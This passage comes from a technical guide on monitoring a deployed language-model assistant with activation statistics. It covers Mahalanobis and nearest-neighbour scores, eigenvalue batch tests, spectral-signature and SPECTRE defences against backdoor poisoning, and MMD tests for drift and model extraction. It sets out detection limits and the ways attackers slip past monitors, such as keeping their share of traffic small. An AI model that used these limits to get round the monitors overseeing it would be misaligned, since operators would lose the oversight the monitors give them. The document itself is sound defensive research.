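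The relative distance is therefore best for inputs that resemble normal ones but fit none of the classes. In Ren and colleagues' test with CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810. On CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant that includes some it doesn't support, it raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 with a pretrained BERT model. The subtraction no longer helped after they fine-tuned BERT on the normal requests, when the ordinary distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the uninformative directions.

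With a single class, MD_k and MD₀ are equal, so their difference is always zero. An operator without classes would have to either fit the second Gaussian to something broader than normal use, such as a general collection of text, or divide the reference set by language or task.

### The cost of dimension

Even with a perfect covariance matrix, an anomaly of a given size is harder to detect when there are more coordinates. After whitening, each coordinate of a normal input has mean zero and variance one, and the squared distance is the sum of the D squared coordinates. If the data are Gaussian, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with mean D and variance 2D. An anomaly that shifts the whitened activations by a length δ raises the mean by δ² regardless of D, but the standard deviation for normal inputs grows as √(2D).

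Take a shift of length 6, meaning six standard deviations in one direction, and a threshold that 1% of normal inputs exceed.

| | 100 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average squared distance, normal inputs | 100 | 4,096 |
| Threshold at 1% FPR | 136 | 4,310 |
| Average squared distance, shifted inputs | 136 | 4,132 |
| Share of shifted inputs caught | about 50% | about 3% |

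In 100 dimensions, the shift brings the average input up to the threshold. In 4,096 dimensions, the same shift moves it only about a sixth of the way there, and the detector catches barely more anomalies than flagging inputs at random would. The shift would have to be about 14.6 standard deviations long for the detector to catch half of them. This required length grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of dimensions.

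The problem is that the operator doesn't know the direction of the shift. If the operator knew it and measured only along that direction, the detector would catch more than 99.9% of the shifted inputs at the same false-positive rate. Much of the advantage of a classifier trained on labelled attacks comes from learning which directions matter from the labels.

Ren and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulation where normal and anomalous data differed in only one coordinate. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.831, while the relative distance, which cancelled out the other coordinates, scored 1.0. *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021) also reports simulations in which irrelevant variables hid the anomalies, even though the distance used the true mean and covariance.

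Anomalies that change the shape of the data without moving its mean are also hard to detect in high dimensions. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) applies a theorem about log-concave distributions, a broad family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian. When such a distribution has mean zero, variance one in every direction and no correlations, nearly all its points lie about √D from the centre, where D is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, that distance is 64. Anomalies with the same mean and covariance as normal inputs would therefore get almost the same distances, however else they differed.

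For the shift of length 6, keeping only 100 of the 4,096 directions raises the share caught from 3% to 50% if the whole shift lies within those 100, and lowers it to 1% if none of it does. An operator can also pool evidence across inputs, because a shift too small to detect in one input may still change the mean or covariance of a batch.

### Anomalies that get low scores

The distance gives little weight to directions in which normal data vary widely. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) describes the same property in factory monitoring, where the distance rises faster when a measurement moves in a direction that barely varies during normal operation. This is usually desirable, but it makes attacks along high-variance directions harder to detect. Suppose English and Spanish conversations have means 10 units apart and a standard deviation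 of one within each language. If the reference set contains equal numbers of each, the standard deviation along the line between the means is 5.1. An attack that shifts an English conversation by 6 units along that line then moves it only about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 6 if measured against English conversations alone. Using a separate mean for each language would fix this, unless the attack moved the conversation close to the other language's mean.

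Activation vectors can also differ widely in length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) studied 44 image models and found that where the Mahalanobis distance worked badly, lengths usually varied far more than they would under a Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix. In one such model, longer vectors got higher anomaly scores, whether or not the images were normal. Black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so detectors missed images that any person would immediately recognise as abnormal.

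Müller and Hein address this by dividing every vector by its length before computing the means, covariance matrix and scores. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this reduced the average share of anomalies the detector missed from 42.5% to 34.9%. Papers on image models often call this share the false-positive rate, because they treat normal images as the positives. They also ran 17 tests with artificial images such as noise. On one model, the detector failed 14 of them with the ordinary distance and none with the normalised distance.

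Normalising also spread the false alarms across more classes. With both methods at a 5% false alarm rate, the ordinary distance raised false alarms on images from 634 of the 1,000 normal classes, and the normalised distance on images from 728. For a deployed assistant, the equivalent check is whether false alarms fall mainly on one language or group of users, since the overall rate doesn't show this.

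A low score can also mean that the network no longer represents the relevant difference, as Feng and colleagues suggested for their safety classifier, but it doesn't prove this. Li and colleagues tested sentences that are grammatical but implausible, such as one in which a customer serves a waitress. The Gaussian scores didn't rise at any intermediate layer. Yet the language models had the information needed to detect these sentences, because their final outputs identified them about as accurately as other kinds of anomaly.

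Ren and colleagues found a similar case with DNA sequences. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, their classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative distance improved over the same period, so the activations still contained the useful information.

An operator can tell the two problems apart by training a simple classifier on the same activations with a few dozen known anomalies, then testing it on other anomalies. If the classifier separates these from normal inputs, a different score may work. If it doesn't, the operator should try another layer or model first.

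### Why the same score works on one model and fails on another

The choice of model can matter more than the choice among these formulas. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested Mahalanobis detectors on a range of image models. Across twelve of them, the ordinary distance missed between 25.3% and 45.7% of anomalies at a 5% false-positive rate. On average, the ordinary and relative distances both missed 37.2%, and normalising the vectors reduced this by only about one percentage point. A model's accuracy at its main task did not reliably predict how well the detectors worked.

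Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the normal data that would predict it, and found two that worked together. The first is *local intrinsic dimensionality*, an estimate of how many directions the data fill in the neighbourhood of a point. If rⱼ is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

LID = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ log(rⱼ / r_k) ]

Data on a thin sheet would have a local dimensionality near 2, even in a space with 4,096 coordinates. The second property is how steeply the within-class variances decline from largest to smallest, measured by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Detection tended to be better in models where the product of local dimensionality and steepness was lower.

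They then tried to improve detection by changing the lengths of the vectors:

φ(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

Setting β to zero leaves the vectors unchanged, and one gives Müller and Hein's normalisation. The best value varied widely across models and kinds of anomaly, and was sometimes negative. Janiak and colleagues' method for choosing β uses only normal data, and it reduced the average share of missed anomalies from 36.0% with standard normalisation to 35.3%.

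That gain is small, and the theory behind it is incomplete. Across models, a lower product went with better detection, but within one model the method's β is often the one that gives the highest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across models need not determine the best setting within one. The large variation between models is more useful for an operator to know about. A detector that works on one model needs testing again on the next, and choosing a good layer probably helps more than refining the formula. These results come from image models, so the numbers may not carry over to language models.

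### Nearest-neighbour scores

A nearest-neighbour detector drops the Gaussian assumption and compares each input with individual reference examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide every activation vector by its length and use the distance to the k-th closest reference example as the anomaly score:

score(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = x / ‖x‖

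Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest of the normalised reference vectors. This score can work when the reference vectors form several clusters or a curved cloud, and it doesn't require inverting a matrix. The detector has to store the reference vectors, but modern search software can find neighbours among billions of them in milliseconds.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the activations of their CIFAR-10 model were Gaussian within each class, and rejected that hypothesis. With k set to 50, their nearest-neighbour detector missed an average of 29.2% of anomalies at a 5% false-positive rate, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers, missing 9.2% against 28.0% for nearest neighbours, but much worse on photographs of places, missing 83.5% against 47.8%.

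Later comparisons with more models favour the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the average share of anomalies that each method missed at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Study | Models | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | 1 | 37.9% | not tested | 29.2% |
| Müller and Hein | 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% | 48.9% |
| Janiak and colleagues | 12 | 37.2% | 36.0% | 40.1% |

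Normalisation may explain part of the disagreement, since Sun and colleagues normalised the vectors for their own method. On one of Müller and Hein's models, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance missed 95.5% of anomalies, nearest neighbours missed 47.0%, and the normalised Mahalanobis distance missed 44.5%. The Gaussian assumption is false for many networks, but a detector can still work well if it gives most anomalies higher scores than most normal inputs.

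Nearest-neighbour scores can raise false alarms on rare but harmless uses. If k is 50 and the reference set contains only 20 examples of some harmless use, the 50th neighbour of a new request of that kind must come from a different use, and may be far enough away to trigger an alarm. A smaller k would help, but it would make the detector more vulnerable when the reference set contains a few copies of an attack, as discussed in the previous section.

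Ordinary distance also gives little weight to directions with small variances. If normal activations have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, a shift of ten standard deviations is only 0.1, which larger differences in other directions can easily hide. Whitening the vectors before searching for neighbours corrects this. *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection* (2024) describes a score of this kind, the *conformance score*, which is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest reference example instead of to the mean. It is an alternative for high dimensions, where distance from the mean may wrongly mark normal points as outliers. The conformance score still needs a reliable covariance matrix, so the operator has to apply shrinkage or reduce the number of directions.

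## Testing a batch of inputs for a changed covariance

An attack can change the statistics of the traffic even if every input in it looks ordinary. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) explains that in many dimensions an outlier can be about as long as a normal vector and about as far from its nearest neighbours. But if many outliers are shifted slightly in the same direction, they raise the variance in that direction, and a test on the whole batch can detect the increase.

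To run the test, the operator whitens the batch using the mean and covariance of the reference set, computes the covariance matrix of the whitened batch, and finds its eigenvalues. In a normal batch, the eigenvalues should all be close to one. An eigenvalue well above one means the batch varies more than normal use does along the corresponding eigenvector.

### How a few shifted inputs change the covariance

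Suppose an attack shifts a share e of the inputs by the same vector, which has length δ after whitening, and leaves them otherwise normal. The batch mean then moves by e times the shift. Measured along the shift, normal inputs now lie on average eδ behind the batch mean, and shifted inputs lie (1 − e)δ ahead of it. Weighting the squares of these distances by the share of each group gives the added variance:

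(1 − e) × e²δ² + e × (1 − e)²δ² = e(1 − e)δ²

The variance in every perpendicular direction stays at one. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) derives the same term without assuming whitened data.

If the attack shifts 1% of inputs by a length of 6, it adds a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 36, or about 0.36. The largest eigenvalue should therefore be about 1.36, before allowing for sampling noise.

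The added variance disappears when the attack shifts the whole batch, because e(1 − e) is then zero. The operator can avoid this by measuring deviations from the reference mean instead of the batch mean, which makes the added variance eδ².

### Noise and the limit of detection

Even a normal batch has some eigenvalues above one, because it is a finite sample. The *Marchenko-Pastur law* gives the range that noise alone produces in a large batch of n whitened inputs with D coordinates:

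(1 − √(D/n))² to (1 + √(D/n))²

For 100 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this range is 0.81 to 1.21. The largest eigenvalue fluctuates slightly around the upper edge, so a threshold that 1% of normal batches exceed would be about 1.22. An eigenvalue below the lower edge can also mean that the batch is less varied than usual, as when one user sends thousands of copies of a template.

An attack produces an eigenvalue outside the noise range only if its added variance, θ, is large enough:

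θ > √(D/n)

Below this limit, the largest eigenvalue stays at the noise edge even as the batch and the dimension grow in proportion. Above it, the largest eigenvalue settles near (1 + θ)(1 + D/(nθ)). In the example, θ is 0.36 and the limit is 0.1, so the largest eigenvalue is about 1.39, well above the noise edge at 1.21. About 28 shifted inputs among the 10,000 would reach the limit. With 4,096 dimensions, the limit rises to 0.64, and the operator would need more than 32,000 inputs to detect the same 1% attack.

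Some papers misstate this limit. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) requires the added variance θ to exceed 1 + √(D/n) when the noise has variance one, and *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) repeats the formula. That is the limit for the total variance, 1 + θ, so it is too high by one when applied to θ. In the example, an operator using this formula would think the test needs about 316 shifted inputs instead of 28.

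The attack leaves a much weaker signal in the mean. The batch mean moves by eδ, or 0.06, while sampling noise moves it by about 0.1. A test on the squared length of the mean with a 1% false alarm rate would catch about half of such batches, while the eigenvalue test would catch nearly all. The gap widens for rarer attacks because the signal in the squared mean is proportional to e², while the added variance is proportional to e. If half of the attack's inputs move one way and half the opposite way, the mean doesn't move, but the variance still rises.

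These calculations assume that the operator knows the reference covariance exactly. If the operator estimates it from another 10,000 inputs, estimation errors raise the noise edge from 1.21 to 1.33. The hypothetical bank from the section on reference data keeps 256 directions, has 12,000 reference conversations and receives 20,000 conversations a day. Its noise edge would be 1.46, and it could detect an attack that causes a shift of length 6 only if the attack made up at least 0.6% of a day's traffic, or about 117 conversations. Testing a week's traffic at once would lower this share only to 0.5%, because the errors in the reference covariance would remain. With daily batches, a reference set ten times as large would lower the share to 0.35%.

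Repeated requests and extreme values in real traffic also widen the noise range. The operator should therefore use the formula to plan the batch size, and set the threshold by running the test on many normal batches of that size.

### Measures of the overall change

The largest eigenvalue reacts to a change in a single direction. Other measures summarise the change across the whole matrix. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, use a normalised Frobenius distance. If R is the reference covariance matrix and B is the batch covariance matrix, it is

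‖B − R‖ / ‖R‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They pair it with a measure for the mean, the distance between the two means divided by the square root of the reference set's total variance. Both measures rose steadily as the test photographs became more strongly brightened.

Without whitening, the Frobenius distance depends mostly on directions with large variances. Suppose the reference set has a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Doubling the smaller variance gives the same distance as raising the larger one by 1%.

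Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, avoid this by whitening first. They compute the *relative covariance*

M = R^(−1/2) B R^(−1/2)

which is the covariance of the batch after whitening with the reference covariance. If its eigenvalues are μ₁ to μ_D, their measure is the mean absolute logarithm:

S = (1/D) Σ |log μⱼ|

It is zero when the two matrices are the same, and doubling a variance counts as much as halving it.

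The table compares the three measures on 10,000 whitened Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions. The last column shows a harmless change in which every variance rises by 3%. The values are approximate and assume that the reference covariance is known exactly.

| Measure | Normal batch | 1% shifted by length 6 | All variances up 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised Frobenius distance | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
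| Mean absolute logarithm | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 1.21 | 1.39 | 1.25 |

The first two measures cannot distinguish the attack from the harmless change, because both combine small changes in many directions with a large change in one. The largest eigenvalue clearly separates the attack from the harmless change, so it is the best of the three for catching a small coordinated attack. The other two are more useful for tracking broad drift.

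The values for the normal batch also show why a covariance distance means little without a baseline. Sharma and colleagues get a baseline by splitting normal inputs into two halves and measuring the distance between them. They trained a small language-model-style network on regression problems with inputs between 0 and 1, then tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. At the final layer, the covariance distance was 0.132 between the two normal halves and 0.642 between the normal and unfamiliar inputs. Before the first layer, the distance between normal and unfamiliar inputs was no higher than the baseline, so the change in covariance arose as the network processed the inputs.

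However, they report that their covariance estimator did not work properly on larger models, which had too many dimensions for the number of samples.

### Spectral signatures of poisoned training data

The best-known use of this idea is in cleaning training data. To plant a backdoor, an attacker can add images that carry a trigger, such as one coloured pixel, and label them all as one target class. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that similar attacks on models of computer code succeeded every time, even when only 1% of the training data were poisoned.

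Tran and colleagues noticed that the poisoned examples in a class tend to share a direction in the network's activations. The trigger is a strong clue to the label, so training amplifies it. They called the resulting increase in variance a *spectral signature*, and used it as follows:

1. Train a network on the possibly poisoned data.
2. For each class, collect the activations of its examples at a late layer and subtract their mean.
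3. Find the direction v in which these activations vary most, which is the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
4. Score each example by its squared projection onto v, ((x − mean) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and train a new network on the rest.

The method needs no clean reference set, but it needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. It also discards some clean examples. If a class contains 500 poisoned images and the defender removes 750 images, at least 250 of the removed images are clean. That is a small loss for a training set, but an operator who blocked live requests in the same proportion would refuse many legitimate users.

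In one of Tran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks, marked images of cars labelled as cats moved the mean activation of the cat class by only about 8% of its length, but raised the largest singular value, which they used to measure spread in the leading direction, by 85%. In each of the eight main attacks that added 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, one round of removal left at most seven poisoned images. In the attack that left seven, retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 89.8% to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% error rate of a network trained on clean data. The same procedure failed when they applied it to the pixels instead of the activations.

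Detecting that a batch contains an attack is easier than identifying which inputs belong to it. Tran and colleagues prove that their method, spectral signatures, can separate the attack inputs from the rest if the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6σ²/e, where σ² is the largest variance within either group and e is the attack's share of the batch. With a variance of one and a 1% share, this requires a shift of about 24.5. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, a shift of 3.2 reaches the limit for detecting the attack. The proof covers very unfavourable distributions, so separation often works with smaller shifts, but it can also fail with them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that spectral signatures missed most poisoned images when their activations barely differed from those of clean ones.

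### Quantum entropy scoring and SPECTRE

A score based on only the leading direction has two weaknesses. An attack may be spread over several directions, so removing the examples that stand out in one direction leaves those that stand out only in the others. And if the activations aren't whitened, the leading direction may just be one in which normal inputs vary a lot.

Dong and colleagues address the first weakness with *quantum entropy scoring*, named after the quantity from physics that they use to derive it. The score combines the squared projections onto all the eigenvectors, with exponentially more weight on those with larger eigenvalues:

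score(x) = Σ wⱼ [(x − mean) · vⱼ]², where wⱼ is proportional to exp(αλⱼ / λ₁)

Here vⱼ is the j-th eigenvector of the whitened batch's covariance matrix, λⱼ is its eigenvalue, λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, and the weights sum to one. When α is zero, every direction counts equally and the score is the squared length of the whitened vector divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the leading eigenvector. Dong and colleagues recommend an α of 4.

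They tested the score on artificial data, on words from a Sherlock Holmes novel mixed with words from Wikipedia articles, and on photographs with dead pixels. Outliers made up a fifth of the data in their comparison with other methods. To whiten the words and photographs, they used separate clean samples, such as another passage from the novel, as an operator would use a reference set. On all three datasets, quantum entropy scores had higher AUROCs than either extreme for a wide range of α. On the artificial data, their advantage over the leading eigenvector grew as the outliers spread over more directions. Methods based on nearest neighbours did poorly on that data.

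Whitening is harder when there is no clean sample. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) studies this case in poisoned CIFAR-10 training data. It found that the spectral signature often lay in a direction of low variance, which the method of Tran and colleagues would miss. With 125 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, the backdoor worked on 63% of marked test images. With between 64 and 256 poisoned images, filtering examples by their projection onto the leading direction removed clean images instead of poisoned ones, which made the backdoor more effective than with no defence.

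SPECTRE starts from the activations of the class that the attacker is targeting, which a separate algorithm identifies. It then works in three steps:

1. Reduce the activations from 4,096 coordinates to a much smaller number of principal components, chosen automatically. Estimating a covariance matrix reliably in the presence of poisoned examples takes a number of examples that grows with the square of the dimension, and each class has only 5,000 clean images.
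2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean majority with a *robust* method, one that limits the influence of a small corrupted share, and whiten all the activations with the result.
3. Compute quantum entropy scores with an α of 4, remove the highest-scoring examples, and retrain.

Hayase and colleagues subtract one from each eigenvalue before weighting it, so the weight depends on how far the variance in that direction exceeds its normal value. The direction with the largest excess gets about 55 times the weight of a direction with no excess.

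The table gives the number of poisoned images left after one round of removal. In the attacks with several triggers, different groups of poisoned images carry different marks, which spreads the signal over more directions.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Left by squared length | Left by quantum entropy | Left by leading direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One trigger | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
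| Two triggers | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three triggers | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

All three scores use robustly whitened activations, so the differences come from the scoring. Quantum entropy was best or tied for best each time, although it left 30 images in the attack with two triggers.

The robust estimate also matters, because whitening with the batch's own covariance makes the variance one in every direction, which erases the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that quantum entropy filtering can fail without whitening, and that filtering by the leading direction can fail after this kind of whitening. The full method isn't dependable against every attack. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean examples on only some datasets.

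An operator with a trusted reference set can use it to whiten live traffic without robust estimation. SPECTRE's approach is more useful for checking the reference set itself for unnoticed attacks. A later section covers how quantum entropy scores performed on language models trained to behave oddly.

### Spectra within a single reply

EigenTrack treats the recent tokens of a single reply as a batch and follows their covariance as the model writes. At each step, it joins the activations from several layers into one vector per token and stacks the vectors for the most recent tokens into a window. It computes 22 features from the eigenvalues of the window's covariance, including the largest eigenvalues, the ratios between them, how evenly the variance is spread, and the distance from the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. A small recurrent neural network then reads the features in sequence and classifies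 the reply.

EigenTrack detected false answers on seven models with AUROCs between 0.824 and 0.941 when it used its best type of recurrent network. It distinguished legal questions from general-knowledge questions with AUROCs between 0.855 and 0.958. Ettori found that windows of about 25 tokens best balanced accuracy and speed.

But EigenTrack trains its classifier on labelled examples of both kinds of reply, so it isn't an anomaly detector in the sense used here, and its results don't show how well it would catch an unfamiliar kind of failure. The labels in the test of false answers are also a problem, because Ettori and colleagues got the true answers by asking about a passage the model had been given, and the false ones by asking a question unrelated to the passage. The classifier could therefore score well partly by recognising that a question didn't fit its passage.

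The Marchenko-Pastur law is a poor guide to noise here because it assumes independent samples, while neighbouring tokens in a reply are closely related. With 30 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, the sample covariance has at most 30 eigenvalues above zero, and under pure noise of variance one they would all fall between about 114 and 161. The distance from this range may still be a useful feature for a trained classifier, but it doesn't give an operator a threshold to use without labels.

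An operator could adapt the method by recording the same features at comparable positions in normal replies and computing each new reply's Mahalanobis distance from them. Ettori and colleagues did not test this version.

### Changes that the covariance misses

Tests based only on means and covariances can't distinguish two clouds of points that match in both, even if the clouds have very different shapes. For example, points spread evenly around a circle of radius √2 have variance one in both directions and no correlation, just like a round Gaussian cloud, but the circle is empty in the middle.

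*Persistent homology* describes a cloud of points by its shape. In the simplest version, the algorithm draws a ball around every point and gradually enlarges the balls. Each point starts as a separate piece, and pieces merge when their balls meet. The algorithm records the radius at each merger. Tight clusters produce many mergers at small radii and a few at large ones. To compare two batches, the algorithm calculates how far one set of radii would have to move to match the other, which is called the Wasserstein distance.

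In *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (2026), Lei Yang compared eight features of this kind with six conventional drift detectors, using two datasets and two embedding models. In one test, Yang rearranged the embeddings without changing their mean. The Wasserstein distance detected the change with an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for the best conventional method, maximum mean discrepancy (explained in the next section). Conventional methods did better when the mix of subtopics changed, and no method did well when only the writing style changed.

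Yang designed these tests to reduce the advantage of conventional detectors, so the result shows that persistent homology can complement them, but not how often real drift takes this form. The test also held only the mean fixed, so the covariance may have changed. Persistent homology took 37 to 45 milliseconds per window, which is fast enough to run alongside a covariance test. Its main disadvantage for an operator is that a change in the overall pattern of mergers identifies the responsible inputs less directly.

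### Finding the inputs responsible

When an eigenvalue exceeds the noise range, the operator can find the inputs that contribute most to it by projecting each whitened input onto its eigenvector and sorting the inputs by the size of the result. Tran and colleagues use the same score to remove training examples, but here a reviewer reads the sorted list.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 inputs are shifted by a length of 6. The estimated eigenvector is close enough to the direction of the shift that shifted inputs have an average projection of about 5.7, while normal inputs average zero, with a standard deviation of about one. Roughly 98 of the 100 inputs with the largest projections would be from the attack. If the reviewer instead read the 100 inputs with the largest Mahalanobis distances, only about 40 would be from the attack, because the distance also includes random variation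 in the other 99 directions.

The agreement is worse near the detection limit. Below it, the leading eigenvector is almost unrelated to the shift and the list is close to a random sample, so reviewers should use this method only after an alarm. An eigenvector's sign is also arbitrary. Reviewers should read the inputs with the largest positive and largest negative projections separately, since an attack may lie at one end and an unrelated harmless use at the other.

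If several eigenvalues exceed the noise range, each may have a different cause. A reviewer can keep the causes apart by reading a separate short list of inputs for each eigenvector. A single ranking by quantum entropy score is a quicker way to find the most suspicious inputs overall. Including some inputs with projections near zero also helps, because a shared topic or template is easier to notice next to ordinary traffic.

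At the bank, for example, the conversations at the top of one list might be from customers asking about a new savings account. The reviewer could mark these as harmless and save them for the next update of the reference set. Another list might contain dozens of differently worded requests to reveal the assistant's instructions. The bank could then search older traffic for conversations with large projections onto the same eigenvector, including those from days when there were too few to raise an alarm.

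## Watching a stream of requests for drift

A test on one batch shows whether today's traffic differs from the reference set. Over months, traffic will differ anyway because customers and their habits change. An operator needs to know how much harmless drift to expect before choosing a test to run every day.

### How much ordinary use changes

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied WildChat, a collection of about a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept the opening messages of English conversations and grouped them by time, type of user (how early people joined and how much they wrote) and place. They then built 192 pairs of groups, in which a model is trained on one group's prompts and tested on the other's. For example, one pair uses prompts from the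 first three months for training and prompts from a later month for testing, and another uses prompts from Tokyo for training and prompts from California for testing.

Seegmiller and Preum's main result is an average loss rate of 73%. For each pair, they fine-tuned two copies of the same small language model, one on the mismatched prompts and the other, the "oracle", on prompts from the same group as the test. Both copies answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the oracle won. It doesn't measure a fall in accuracy, and a slightly better answer counts as much as a far better one.

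The table gives averages over three base models. The similarity measure, MAUVE, compares the embeddings of two collections of text and is close to 1 when the collections are alike. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| Training and test prompts differ in | Similarity | Oracle won | Mismatched model won | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
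| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The first row matters most for a service that keeps the same customers, and there the two models won about equally often. The table also shows that the size of a drift is a poor guide to how much it hurts performance. Prompts from different types of user were slightly more alike than prompts from different times, yet the oracle won about twice as often in the comparisons between users as in those over time. The design may explain part of this gap. Both models trained on many of the same early months in the comparisons over time, but they shared no training group in the comparisons between users. Heavy users also often reused templates, so the oracle may have trained on near copies of its test prompts.

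Harmless drift can also trigger too many alerts from a detector that scores inputs one at a time. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) measured each recording's Mahalanobis distance from genuine and from fake training recordings, and sent it to review if it was far from both or close to both. On new recordings from the benchmark used for training, the alert rate was about 20% for two speech detectors and about 80% for two others, partly because the genuine recordings had drifted. On a different benchmark, one detector alone accepted 59% of fakes as genuine. Adding the monitor cut this to below 1%, but by sending 99.7% of all recordings to review.

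### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, including the differences in shape that covariance tests miss. It uses a similarity function, or kernel, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ determines how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. A common choice is the median distance between reference points.

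If two batches come from the same distribution, a point in one batch is on average as similar to the points in the other batch as to those in its own. MMD therefore adds the average similarities within the two batches and subtracts twice the average similarity between them:

MMD² = mean k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + mean k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2 × mean k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two averages leave out each point's similarity to itself. For example, with the batches {0, 1} and {3, 4} and σ = 1, the similarity within each batch is 0.607 and the average similarity between them is 0.039, so MMD² is 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.079, or about 1.13. For two batches from the same distribution, MMD² scatters around zero and is sometimes negative.

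As with the covariance tests, the operator sets the threshold using past harmless traffic. They draw two random batches, compute the MMD between them, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. For a 1% false alarm rate, they set the threshold at the value that 1% of the results exceed.

A *permutation test* needs no such history. The operator pools the reference and new batches, repeatedly shuffles the inputs into two batches of the original sizes, and counts how often a shuffled pair gives an MMD at least as large as the real one. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) proves that permutation keeps false alarms at the chosen rate for any sample size, even when trained neural networks supply the statistic, as long as they compute it on data held out from their training.

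Attackers can evade MMD by mixing their requests with those of normal users. If a share e of a batch comes from an attack, the expected MMD² is e² times its value for a batch made up entirely of the attack. At a 5% share, the signal is 1/400 of its full strength. Sampling noise in MMD² shrinks as 1/n, where n is the batch size, so detectability depends roughly on e²n. If an attacker halves the share, the operator needs batches about four times as large to detect the attack equally well.

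### Detecting model extraction in API traffic

In a *model extraction* attack, someone sends a model thousands of queries and trains a copy on its replies. Each query may be an ordinary sentence or exam question, so scoring queries individually doesn't help much. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) embed each query with a small text encoder and use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare windows of 1,500 queries with normal traffic. They average the score over 20 random reference batches and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores between harmless batches.

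Across fourteen combinations of attack and normal traffic, the detector raised an alarm on 0.3% of harmless windows. It caught 59.0% of windows in which 5% of the queries were attacks, 93.7% at a 10% share, and all of them at 25% or more. The false alarm rate is far below the 5% expected from the threshold, probably because an average over 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. A batch score based on Mahalanobis distance caught 70.5% of windows at the 5% share but raised alarms on 14.2% of harmless ones.

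Larger windows caught more attacks, as the e²n rule predicts. In a smaller test on five of the combinations, with attack queries making up 5% of each window, windows of 100 queries caught 1.2% of attacks and windows of 1,500 caught 74.4%. Grouping queries by account can help even more. If one attacker sends 75 of the 1,500 queries in a window, e²n is 0.05² × 1,500, or about 4. Testing that account's 75 queries separately raises e to 1 and e²n to 75. But an attacker can use many accounts, and testing every account multiplies the opportunities for false alarms.

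Liu and colleagues also added attack queries to the reference data, which are supposed to contain none.

| Attack queries in the reference data | Harmless windows flagged | Windows with 5% attacks flagged | Windows with 10% attacks flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

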